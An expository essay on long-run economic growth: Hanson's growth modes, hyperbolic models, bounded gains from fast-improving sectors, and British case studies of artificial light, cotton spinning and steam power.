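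He also interpreted the exponents economically. For the change from hunting to farming, a is 2.4, so the two together produce less than the sum of their separate outputs, which makes sense for ways of life that compete for the same land and labour. For industry, a is 0.094, and an exponent well below 1 means that old and new reinforce each other, as when better farming frees workers for factories. (The exponent is not itself the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − a) when a is below 1.) The economic reading is limited because, with a at 0.094, total output at the crossover is about 1,600 times as large as either term alone, so the terms can't be sectors with measurable output.

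Roodman pointed out that the exponentials in the plain sum all run back to the beginning, which implies that the seeds of industry already existed among our ape-like ancestors. If the industrial term could support about two billion people at subsistence level in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, it could support one person around 1440 and a billionth of a person a few centuries earlier. Hanson suggested that a new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology, in which case its curve has a real starting date.

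### Extrapolating to a further mode

Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by assuming that it would speed up growth by the same factor as an earlier transition, and dividing industry's doubling time by that factor. He counted the shift from animal evolution, in which the largest brain size doubled about every 34 million years, to hunting as one of these transitions. Using the constant-elasticity fit, he got a doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the transition. His estimates of when industry would end vary much more. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it should have ended in 1996 or 1976, respectively, and if it lasts for as many as brain growth did, it will end in 2072.

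In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson applied speed-ups of 60 to 250 times to a 15-year doubling time and gave the result as "a week to a month". Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months. His range fits the 6.3-year doubling time, which the article doesn't mention. Either way, the method extrapolates from two or three earlier transitions. Cold Takes notes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, though it considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess if they do.

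### What makes a fast process a new mode

Hanson's explanation for a change of mode is that a fast process, instead of slowing down as it comes up against the size of the economy, keeps its speed and comes to dominate. The weighted average above shows what that requires. Total growth g can reach g_new only if the weight w approaches 1 while g_new stays high. Anyone looking for a new mode can therefore check three things:

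- While still small, the process already grows at about the rate that the whole economy will later reach.
- It does not slow down as its share of the economy rises.
- Total growth speeds up until it matches the growth rate of the process.

Of the three criteria, only rapid early growth can be checked in advance, and it is weak evidence. Percentage growth on an S-curve is fastest at the start, so almost any young technology looks promising. Most of them fail because their growth slows. Total growth is the most demanding criterion, since the growth rate of the whole economy has to rise and stay high long enough to rule out a boom.

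Hanson looked for processes that were already growing at the industrial rate before industry had much effect on world product. His best candidate was science. Citing the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, a time when world product took about a century to double. He suggested that the industrial era might be distinctive because knowledge spread through networks of specialists who wrote to one another, rather than from neighbour to neighbour along with seeds and tools, as it had before.

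Journals clearly grew fast while science was small. It is harder to say whether they kept growing fast as their share of world product rose, because a count of journals has no market value and so no such share. Price expected the growth of science to level off, since at the existing rate scientists would eventually outnumber the population. World product came close to doubling every 15 years in the late twentieth century, as the sum of exponentials requires.

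The match is less impressive because Hanson could choose among different measures of science. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so some measure of science would have matched any industrial doubling time between those figures. His preferred fit had a doubling time of 6.3 years, and to match it he had to suppose a very broad measure of science-like activity, for which he offered no data. Hanson himself called the coincidence weak evidence. Particular industries, such as British cotton, would be a stricter test because their output has a price.

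### World growth since 1950

In the same 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson examined Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003. World growth was relatively steady, and he found no acceleration that he could attribute to a particular technology, although the period includes jet travel, antibiotics, container shipping, the transistor and the internet. By the three conditions, computing had the fast early growth of a new mode throughout the period, but total growth showed no sign of rising toward computing's rate.

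These technologies could have been important even though growth stayed steady. Hanson argued that the more parts a system has, the more smoothly it improves, and the world economy has more parts than anything else people have made. Innovators also use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. Keeping the growth rate steady may require a long series of major inventions.

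Growth has slowed since then. At the 3.1 per cent that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026, world product takes 22.6 years to double. Both of Hanson's fits give faster growth than this. The sum gives 4.7 per cent a year. In the constant-elasticity fit, growth should still be speeding up, and the formula for g gives 5.9 per cent for 2026, a doubling every 12 years. Official figures lack De Long's allowance for better products, but even with 0.7 points added for this, the current doubling time is about 18.5 years. One slow decade would prove little about modes that last for centuries, but the fit Hanson preferred has done worse than the other, and recent data do not support the claim that total growth is heading for a 6-year doubling time.

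### Smooth acceleration instead of modes

Several researchers see no separate modes in the record, only growth that has sped up all along. In this view the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = s·yᴮ

Here y is world product, and s and B are constants. Growth is exponential if B is zero. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic, meaning each doubling takes less time than the last and y reaches infinity at a finite date. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates in De Long's data rise roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy, which corresponds to a B of about 1.

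The usual explanation of why growth sped up comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who published it in 1993. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Better ideas raise output, and in a world near subsistence higher output feeds more people, who have still more ideas. One objection, raised in the discussion of the online essay *Phase transitions and AGI*, is that the Industrial Revolution began in Europe, not in China or India, and spread to those countries only with great difficulty. If population alone set the pace of invention, one would expect the reverse. But Kremer's argument concerns the total population of people in contact with one another, and Europe had long traded ideas with the rest of Eurasia, so the argument predicts roughly when growth speeds up but not where.

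Hanson also tried a simple hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10 per cent and reached infinity in 2004. Roodman tested the idea more fairly by adding random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention at one date affects everything that follows. Using data from 10,000 BC onwards, he estimated B at 0.55 and found that most observations fell near the middle of the range his model predicted. The median date at which world product becomes infinite was 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, not as a literal forecast.

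With B at 0.55, each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, so at that ratio the next three doublings would take about 13, 9 and 6 years, and infinitely many would occur before about 2060. But doubling in 13 years requires growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, and growth since 2019 has been well below that.

Roodman reported the same kind of failure in earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than his model predicted, and since 1960 growth has not accelerated as much as predicted. A jump to a faster growth rate that then stays constant would produce this pattern of errors. Another explanation is the fall in birth rates, which breaks the link from output to population growth in Kremer's loop. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s.

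The modes account is incomplete because nobody has a good theory of why growth should be constant. Roodman showed that steady growth almost never occurs in the standard models if population, capital and technology all depend on output. Economists get steady growth by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Hanson's idea of a minimum size may explain why a mode begins when it does, but not why the growth rate then stays constant for thousands of years.

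The choice matters less for forecasting than it might seem, because an endless series of modes also reaches infinity at a finite date if each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and grows a hundred times as fast as the last. Hanson stopped at one further mode because he expected growth to run into physical limits soon afterwards.

### Doubts about the early data

Ben Garfinkel, whose critique Cold Takes cites as part of an ongoing debate, doubts that the data are good enough to settle the matter. Most population estimates from before modern times are historians' educated guesses. When Garfinkel fitted the hyperbolic equation to population data that stop at 1700, his estimate of B was not clearly different from zero. The evidence for continuous acceleration therefore comes largely from the last three centuries, when everyone agrees that growth sped up. He considers it at least as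 plausible that foraging, farming and industrial societies grew in different ways, and that growth within each era was irregular.

Growth probably sped up somewhere between the first farmers and the eighteenth century, but the figure for AD 1 is too uncertain to prove it. If output grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it some 13,000 times, whereas the population rose only about fiftyfold, from about 4 million to perhaps 200 million. If output only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same rate would imply roughly a hundredfold rise over the previous 10,000 years, which is much closer to the population estimates. A speed-up would be a problem for a model with one constant rate since 10,000 BC, but not for Hanson's, in which farming becomes the largest term only after 5000 BC. His 900-year doubling time gives about 47-fold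 growth from then until AD 1, close to the estimates.

Roodman tested how much the errors matter by cutting his earliest figures to about a third, with smaller cuts for later dates, and then by raising them in the same proportions. The date of infinity moved only to 2050 and 2043, respectively. This test covers figures that are all too high or all too low, but not their lack of independence. Roodman notes that demographers have copied and adjusted one another's estimates for decades. The test also does not address the gaps he filled by assumption. He assumed that income rose and fell with population between Maddison's dates, so his series shows income per person falling slightly in the century of the Black Death, when historians think European incomes rose.

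### Productivity that grows by addition

The growth rate stays constant within each of Hanson's modes and rises along the hyperbolic curve. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) argues that the growth rate falls within an era. The paper compares an exponential model of total factor productivity, in which productivity rises by a constant percentage each year, with an additive model, in which it rises by a constant amount.

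With its 1947 level set at 1, American productivity has risen by about 0.025 a year. That was growth of 2.5 per cent at first, but only 1.25 per cent after forty years, when productivity had doubled, and 1 per cent after sixty. The second doubling takes eighty years. In the additive model, the slowdown in productivity growth that has long puzzled economists needs no separate explanation.

To test the models, Jones and colleagues forecast American productivity ten years ahead from each year since 1890, estimating the trend only from data up to that year. They initially gave the exponential model a 90 per cent chance of being right. The data up to 1960 did not clearly favour either model, but by 2022, the end of the sample, nearly all the probability had shifted to the additive model. The additive model also had smaller forecast errors in 22 of the 23 countries they examined. For China, where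 productivity took off around 1980 after a long stagnation, the result was unclear.

A straight line can't describe the whole of history, though. The post-war line, extended backwards from 1947, reaches zero in 1907. The yearly gain must therefore have been smaller in the past, and the American data do show it jumping in the 1930s. Jones and colleagues cite earlier work by Philippon that finds straight-line growth at the technological frontier from 1650 to 1830, from 1830 to 1930, and since 1930, with a larger yearly gain in each period than in the one before. This history also has separate eras, but the breaks fall in different places from Hanson's, and the growth rate declines within each era.

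The additive result also concerns productivity, not world product. Firms invest in more capital when productivity rises, so output per hour rises by growing amounts even when productivity rises by equal amounts. The percentage growth of output per hour still falls. World product also depends on the number of workers and on how quickly poorer countries adopt methods that richer ones already use.

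## How one fast sector affects total growth: a worked example and the case of artificial light

### Growth weighted by shares

The growth rate of total output is an average of the growth rates of its sectors, in which each sector counts in proportion to its share of spending:

g = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + …

Suppose computing makes up 1 per cent of an economy and grows at a continuous rate of 40 per cent a year, while everything else grows at 3 per cent. Computing contributes 0.4 percentage points and the rest 2.97, so total output grows at 3.37 per cent. It doubles in about 20.6 years, compared with 23.1 years at 3 per cent growth. If a new kind of chip raised computing's growth to 80 per cent, total output would grow at only 3.77 per cent. With computing growing at 40 per cent, its share of the economy would have to be about 8 per cent for total growth to reach 6 per cent. That share is the 3 extra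 points of total growth divided by the 37-point gap between the two sectors' growth rates.

Productivity needs slightly different weights, because firms sell to one another as well as to consumers. The economist Charles Hulten worked them out in 1978. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, write his theorem as

d ln TFP = Σ λᵢ · d ln Aᵢ

Here TFP is the whole economy's total factor productivity, Aᵢ is the productivity of producer i, and λᵢ is that producer's sales divided by GDP. Take an economy in which a miller sells flour for £30 to a baker, who sells bread for £100. GDP is £100 but total sales are £130, so the weights add up to 1.3. If the miller and the baker each get 1 per cent more out of their inputs, the economy gets about 1.3 per cent more bread, because the baker has more flour and also gets more bread from it. An economist who knows a chipmaker's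 sales can therefore estimate the effect of better chips without tracing where each chip goes.

The theorem holds only for an efficient economy, roughly one with competitive prices and no monopolies, and only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate the second limit with Walmart and the electricity industry, each with sales of roughly 4 per cent of American GDP. The theorem implies that a small loss of productivity would do the same damage in either. But a large loss in electricity would be much worse, since shoppers can go elsewhere while few businesses can run without power. As electricity became scarcer, its price and its share of spending would rise, and each further loss would do more damage. They calculate that such effects raised the damage from the oil shocks of the 1970s from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output.

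The same mechanism reduces the effect of large improvements. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, a good's share of spending falls as it gets cheaper, so each further improvement adds less to total growth.

### When the shares move

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, worked out how the shares move, for a given elasticity σ, in an economy that makes only two things, which he called information and handicrafts. Both use the same input, which can be thought of as labour. Productivity grows at a rate h₁ in information and h₂ in handicrafts, and competition passes every gain on to buyers as a lower price. The ratio of information's share of spending to that of handicrafts then grows at the rate

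(h₁ − h₂)·(σ − 1)

Total consumption per worker grows at the average of h₁ and h₂, weighted by the current shares. Workers may move between sectors as the shares change, but this does not affect the total, because at the margin a worker produces goods of equal value in both.

Suppose information starts with 2 per cent of spending and its productivity grows 40 per cent a year, while productivity in handicrafts grows 3 per cent a year. Total growth then starts at 3.74 per cent, whatever the elasticity.

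| Elasticity of substitution | Information's share after 10 years | After 20 years | Total growth after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 0.05% | 3.02% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 3.74% |
| 1.5 | 11.5% | 45% | 19.7% |

With an elasticity of 1.5, the doubling time of total output falls from 18.5 years to 3.5 in two decades. Information would then meet all three conditions for starting a new growth mode. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same rate of technological improvement, total growth falls back to 3 per cent. After twenty years, people buy about 40 times as much information, relative to handicrafts, as they did at the start, but its relative price has fallen by a factor of more than 1,600, so they spend very little on it.

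The figures depend on the strong assumptions that the elasticity never changes, that productivity in each sector grows at a constant rate, that people divide their spending the same way whether they are rich or poor, and that progress in information has no effect on productivity in handicrafts.

Economists know the case of low elasticity as Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who studied the finances of the performing arts with William Bowen in the 1960s. Performing a string quartet takes four players as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. But the players will eventually leave for other work unless their wages keep up with those in industries where productivity rises, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If audiences keep buying tickets, the slow sector takes a growing share of spending, and total growth gradually falls towards the slow sector's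 rate. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that shifts of this kind took 20 percentage points off the growth of American total factor productivity between 1948 and 2014, or about 0.3 points a year. Nordhaus, who looked at consumer spending instead, found a reduction of only about 0.1 points a year.

Nordhaus called the opposite case "cost euphoria". With an elasticity above 1, total growth rises towards the fast sector's rate but cannot exceed it, so in the example it levels off at 40 per cent a year. Growth without an upper limit would also require substitution in production, with computers replacing labour.

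Even in the euphoria case, total growth can rise slowly. In Nordhaus's example, computers account for 2.0 per cent of spending in 2000, their relative price falls by 10 per cent a year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Their share reaches about 2.6 per cent after a decade, which adds 0.06 percentage points to total growth. At that pace, computers would take about 156 years to reach half of all spending.

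Nordhaus wrote that this example almost exactly matched the actual rise in computers' share over the decade. But *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a preliminary paper by Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses a different measure, computers' share of all income earned by labour and capital in American private business. That share rises from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and then falls to 3.0 per cent. Jones and Tonetti take the fall as a sign of an elasticity below 1. Neither record measures σ cleanly, since a share can also change because incomes rise or somebody finds a new use for computers.

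### A limit on the total gain

When the elasticity is below 1, the fast sector can add only a limited amount to total output, however long it goes on improving. Let s be its share and D the gap between the two rates of productivity growth. At any moment, the fast sector adds s·D to total growth, compared with an economy in which it improves only as fast as the rest. Nordhaus's formula for the shares gives

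ds/dt = −(1 − σ)·D·s·(1 − s)

It follows that ln(1 − s) rises at the rate (1 − σ)·D·s, and so

s·D = [1/(1 − σ)] · d ln(1 − s)/dt

Adding this up over time, from an initial share s₀ to a later share s_T, gives the total extra output in logarithms:

[ln(1 − s_T) − ln(1 − s₀)] / (1 − σ)

As the fast sector keeps improving, its share shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears. The most it can ever add is

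−ln(1 − s₀) / (1 − σ)

With an initial share of 2 per cent and an elasticity of 0.5, this limit is 0.0404, or about 4 per cent of output. The first halving of the relative price adds about 1.2 per cent, the second 0.8 and the third 0.6. Each halving adds about 71 per cent as much as the one before, so the total stays below the limit however many times the price halves.

The limit doesn't depend on the gap D, so a faster technology only gets the economy there sooner. With a gap of 37 points, the economy gets nine tenths of the gain in about twelve and a half years, and with a gap of 74 points it takes half that time. The limit is the same even if D changes from year to year. A new paradigm that takes over just as the old one runs out can therefore keep computing power per dollar growing exponentially, or make it grow faster, while the economy gains only what is left of the same 4 per cent.

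Kurzweil's chain of technologies depends on substitution between machines. Buyers who want calculations will readily replace an old machine with a better one, so a new paradigm can take over a whole market. Total growth depends on whether calculations can also replace food, housing or haircuts. Baqaee and Farhi note more generally that firms in the same industry are mostly substitutes for one another, while whole industries are mostly complements.

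The limit is low only if the fast sector's initial share is small and the elasticity is well below 1. The table gives the largest multiple by which the fast sector could ever raise total output, again compared with an economy where that sector improves no faster than the rest.

| Initial share of the fast sector | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.03 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
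| 10% | 1.16 | 1.23 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 4 | 1,024 |
| 90% | 27 | 100 | 10 billion |

An elasticity of 0.9 is hard to tell apart from 1 in real data, so the limit may be too high to matter for a large sector, but it still matters for a small one. If computing accounts for 2 per cent of spending and the elasticity is 0.9, all future progress in computing would add 22 per cent to output, about as much as seven years of ordinary growth at 3 per cent.

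Jones and Tonetti reach a similar result for production. They treat output as produced by many tasks that cannot easily replace one another, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite as long as others, which they call weak links, remain scarce. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog reply to Jones, objects that sufficiently general AI would take over the weak links too, after which the elasticity would no longer matter. The two positions are mathematically compatible, since the limit goes to infinity as the initial share of the fast sector approaches 100 per cent. They differ on how much of the economy will stay slow. Jones himself writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links.

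### What the two-sector model leaves out

The model has a fixed list of goods, but people find new uses for a cheap technology, and a new use can raise its share of spending. If computing had fallen to 2 per cent of spending and a popular new application brought it back to 4 per cent, the most that further progress could add would roughly double, from 4.1 to 8.5 per cent of output. Those who expect computing to transform growth can reasonably answer the bounded-gain result by saying that new uses will keep raising computing's share. For that to happen, new uses must keep arriving fast enough to offset the effect of falling prices.

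Using total sales as the initial share accounts for use by other firms, because Hulten's weights include sales to firms. Nordhaus reports that businesses made 77 per cent of American purchases of information technology in 2002 and consumers made 23 per cent, so a model of consumer spending alone would miss most of the sector.

Adding the benefits to users on top of that would count them twice. Cotton mills were among the first customers for gas lighting, which they used to run on winter evenings. They bought gas for the extra evening output, so their demand for light already reflects that output. But it doesn't reflect any benefit to people who didn't pay for the light, such as rivals who copied a mill's new way of organising shifts.

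The most important omission is the effect of computers on research. If computers help scientists and engineers in every field, productivity in handicrafts also grows faster, and none of the model's limits apply to that growth. Raising growth in the rest of the economy by just a tenth of a percentage point would add 4 per cent to output after forty years, as much as the entire gain from cheap computing in the example, and the gain would keep growing.

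### Artificial light from candles to filament bulbs

Artificial light is a good test of this reasoning because it has a long price record and a simple physical unit, the lumen-hour. A lumen measures how much light a lamp gives out. A candle gives about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt filament bulb about 860. A lumen-hour is one lumen for one hour, whether the light comes from whale oil or a light-emitting diode (LED).

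Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of light back to Babylonian times. He told the radio programme WFDD's *History Light 6 Minutes and 47 Seconds* that improvements were very modest until about 1800, when the pace changed enormously. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* gives his figures for how much light each technology got out of a watt of power:

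| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti (whale wax) candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Electric filament bulb, 1990 | 14.2 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68.3 |

Lighting went through a succession of paradigms much like the one in computing. British figures collected by Our World in Data show improvement within each technology and larger jumps between them. Candles improved from 28 to 80 lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour between 1700 and 1900, and gas from 68 to 880 between 1800 and 1950. Early gas lighting was therefore no more efficient than candles later became, and both kept improving long after a successor had arrived. Gas lamps got much brighter once they had to compete with electricity, when makers fitted them with a mantle, a fine mesh that glows in the flame.

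Artificial light used to be a serious expense. Econlife's *The Light Side of Economic Growth* (2018) describes how the household of a president of Harvard spent two days in 1743 making 78 pounds of tallow candles. Six months later, he noted that they were all gone. By 1900, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, a 60-hour week's wages bought ten days of continuous light from a carbon filament bulb a hundred times as bright as a candle. By 1920, the same work bought more than five months of continuous light from tungsten filament bulbs, and by 1990 it bought ten years.

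Most of the fall in the price of light came from better lamps. From 1300 to 2000, the price of the energy used for lighting in Britain fell tenfold, while lighting efficiency rose nearly 1,400-fold, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*.

### Spending on light in Britain

Nordhaus's series covers only the price of light. *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000* (Fouquet and Pearson, 2005) adds estimates of how much light people in Britain used. Multiplying price by quantity gives the spending in the table. All prices are in year-2000 pounds.

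| Year | Price of a million lumen-hours | Light used, trillion lumen-hours | Spending on light | Yearly fall in price since previous date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | £13,690 | 0.008 | £0.11 billion | – |
| 1800 | £6,630 | 0.05 | £0.33 billion | 1.5% |
| 1850 | £1,175 | 0.35 | £0.41 billion | 3.5% |
| 1900 | £276 | 11 | £3.0 billion | 2.9% |
| 1950 | £10 | 250 | £2.5 billion | 6.6% |
| 2000 | £1.70 | 1,270 | £2.2 billion | 3.5% |

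A million lumen-hours is about as much light as a 60-watt filament bulb gives in seven weeks of continuous use. In Britain, the price of that much light fell by a factor of more than 160 between 1900 and 2000. The British used 115 times as much light in 2000 as in 1900, but spent over a quarter less on it.

Fouquet and Pearson's later paper, *Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), puts British GDP per head in 2000 at 15 times its level in 1800. Its figures for light imply that the population nearly quadrupled, so total output rose about 58-fold. Spending on light rose only 6.5-fold, so its share of output fell to about a ninth of its earlier level. British GDP was about £1 trillion in 2000, which makes light's share roughly 0.2 per cent in that year and just under 2 per cent in 1800. The 1800 figure is plausible beside Econlife's estimate that a typical middle-class urban household then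 spent about 4 per cent of its income on light, since poorer and rural families would have gone to bed earlier.

If the falling price of light caused the whole fall in its share, the elasticity of substitution was about 0.74. The bounded-gain formula then implies that two centuries of progress in lighting made Britain's output about 7 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been, which is 0.03 percentage points of growth per year. If light had kept its share of nearly 2 per cent throughout, the gain would have been 17 per cent. Both gains are small parts of the 58-fold rise in output, although the price of light fell by a factor of 3,900.

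The early data are weak. Many prices from before the mid-nineteenth century come from a few institutions in the south of England, and Fouquet and Pearson filled some gaps by interpolation. They advise readers to look at orders of magnitude. They compared actual use of light with what it would have been if consumption had risen in proportion to both incomes and the fall in price, and did not estimate demand statistically. Use per head would have grown 160,000-fold since 1750 but actually grew nearly 40,000-fold. They concluded that demand was inelastic, though less so than for transport or mechanical power. Neither this comparison nor the figure of 0.74 can separate the effect of lower prices from that of higher incomes.

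The assumption of a constant elasticity does not fit the data on light very well. Between 1750 and 1800 the price of light halved, the British used about six times as much of it, and spending on it tripled, while total output rose by perhaps 40 per cent. Light's share of spending therefore roughly doubled, as it would with an elasticity above 1. By 1850 the share had fallen by about half.

Lighting's share of output may have risen again by 1900, when gas was widespread and kerosene was beginning to light poorer homes. Spending in the table grows more than sevenfold between 1850 and 1900, while British output roughly triples. But the rise depends on a doubtful price for 1900, £276 per million lumen-hours. Fouquet and Pearson's own figures for the price of lighting fuel and the efficiency of lamps that year imply about £120. Averaging over candles, gas, kerosene and electricity may explain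 the difference. At £120, spending in 1900 would have been only £1.3 billion, and the share would have hardly changed since 1850.

The share of spending that went to light clearly shrank in the twentieth century as the price of light fell. The price fell fastest between 1900 and 1950, when electric bulbs replaced gas. Fouquet and Pearson suggest that demand for light was starting to saturate by the end of the century. A household that already lights every room has little use for ten times as much light, however cheap it is. So a rising share of spending in a technology's early decades, when most people still have too little of it, is poor evidence that the share will keep rising.

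Nordhaus found that conventional price indexes had overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century, because they tracked the cost of candles, fuel and bulbs and missed most of the improvement in the light they gave. He suggested that official statistics might therefore have significantly understated the growth of real wages and output. Light alone gives this limited support, because its effect on total output is weighted by its share of spending. An error by a factor of 1,000 in the price of something that takes 2 per cent of spending changes estimated total output by about 15 per cent, and by less if the share falls. A large understatement of economic growth would require similar errors for many other goods.

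Homes began using LEDs after these series end. An LED bulb that replaces a 60-watt filament bulb uses eight or nine watts, so it gives around 100 lumens per watt, four times the British average for all lamps in 2000. If that cut the price of light to a quarter, the gain would be at most about 0.3 per cent of output, because light was by then 0.2 per cent of spending. The same proportional improvement in 1800 would have been worth up to nine times as much.

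## Cotton and steam in Britain's industrial revolution

Lighting accounted for just under 2 per cent of British output in 1800, so a fall in its price could hardly change the growth rate of the whole economy. The effect of cotton and steam is harder to judge, because new machines followed one another in both during the century when British growth sped up for good. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, the economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) reports that British output grew by 0.6 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780 and by 2.4 per cent a year between 1831 and 1873, which shortened the doubling time from about 116 years to 29. Whether the machines caused this acceleration depends on how large their industries were and when other industries began to improve.

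### From the jenny to the self-acting mule

A spinning wheel made one thread at a time. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of 1764 let one person turn several spindles at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame, patented in 1769, stretched the cotton between pairs of rollers and made thread strong enough for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth. Samuel Crompton's mule of 1779 combined rollers with a moving carriage and could spin much finer yarn. Richard Roberts's self-acting mule, perfected around 1830, moved the carriage without relying on a spinner's strength or skill. The machines were used alongside one another for decades because they suited different yarns.

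Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution* traces how prices changed, mostly using the account books of cotton firms. Adjusted for inflation, a pound of fine yarn cost 761 pence in the late 1780s, 80 pence in 1800–04 and 52 pence in the mid-1820s. The price halved about every four and a half years until 1800–04, then fell so slowly that halving would have taken nearly forty years. The price of coarse yarn fell less, from 47 pence a pound to 10 over the whole period.

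Yarn prices include the cost of raw cotton, which better spinning machines do not reduce. Harley also calculated the spinning margin, which is the price of the yarn in a standard piece of cloth minus the price of the raw cotton in that yarn. The margin fell from 31.5 shillings in 1782–85 to 8.2 in 1796–1800 and 2.7 in 1811–15, then barely changed, reaching 2.5 in 1826–30. Nearly all of the fall came within thirty years, as on an S-curve. Harley found no sign of exceptional profits after the late 1780s, so most of the fall must reflect lower costs.

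Even within the cotton industry, slow progress in weaving limited the gain from cheaper spinning. Weaving technology hardly improved until the 1820s, and weavers' wages rose steeply at first because cheap yarn had made weavers scarce. Weaving accounted for about 12 per cent of the price of cloth in 1782–85 and 52 per cent in 1811–15. Over those thirty years the spinning margin fell to about a twelfth of its earlier level, while the price of cloth fell only to two fifths.

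### From Newcomen to high pressure

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Cold water condensed the steam inside the cylinder, and air pressure then pushed the piston down. James Watt's engine, patented in 1769, condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot and the engine wasted much less fuel. High-pressure engines used the steam itself to push the piston. Cornish tin mines adopted them early in the nineteenth century because coal was expensive there, but they were not profitable in textile mills until better boilers appeared in the 1840s.

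A Newcomen engine burned about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine needed 12.5 pounds, the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century 5, and those of the early twentieth century 2. Crafts gives the yearly cost of a horsepower in a Lancashire mill as £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, £13.40 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910. After 1830 the cost halved about every 34 years, and Crafts remarks that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law.

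Steam also spread slowly. By 1830, Britain's steam engines had a capacity of about 160,000 horsepower, only as much as its water wheels, and made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital stock. Steam capacity grew thirteenfold by 1870, but farming and most services apart from transport still used almost no steam power.

### How much steam added to growth

Crafts divided steam's contribution to growth in output per worker into two parts. The first is the effect of giving each worker more steam power, which he calculated by multiplying the growth in horsepower per worker by steam's share of national income. Between 1760 and 1800, horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year and steam's share of national income was about 0.1 per cent, so this part was 0.004 percentage points a year. The second is the money users saved because engines had become cheaper to run. This saving reached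 0.2 per cent of output by 1800, which averages 0.005 points a year over the period. The two parts add up to about 0.01 points a year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

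Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker peaked about eighty years after Watt's patent, when railways contributed more than factory engines. Crafts's growth accounts imply that output per worker rose by about 0.4 per cent a year between 1780 and 1831, and that steam accounted for at most about a twentieth of that growth. Between 1831 and 1873, output per worker rose by about 1.15 per cent a year, and steam accounted for roughly a quarter of the growth.

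These figures leave out any gains to people who did not pay for them. Crafts argues that such gains were negligible before 1850. He cites the historian Nick von Tunzelmann, who found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. After 1850 the gains may have been much larger, because better engines made bigger factories practical and steamships cut the cost of trade. That would strengthen the conclusion that steam came too late to explain the first rise in growth.

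### The Crafts–Harley revision

Economic historians once dated a sudden take-off in growth to the decades around 1800, relying mainly on estimates that Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in 1962. Harley in 1982 and Crafts in 1985 recalculated output and found a slower rise.

| Estimate | Period | Output growth, % a year | Total factor productivity growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier (Feinstein, 1981) | 1761–1800 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
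| | 1801–1830 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| | 1831–1860 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| Revised (Crafts) | 1760–1780 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| | 1780–1831 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| | 1831–1873 | 2.4 | 0.75 |

The difference arises partly from the weight given to each industry. If cotton output rises tenfold while everything else doubles, total output rises 2.8-fold when cotton has a weight of 10 per cent, but 4.4-fold when it has a weight of 30 per cent. Deane and Cole's textile index used weights from 1801, when cotton goods were still expensive. By 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of the index, although its true share was nearer 40 per cent.

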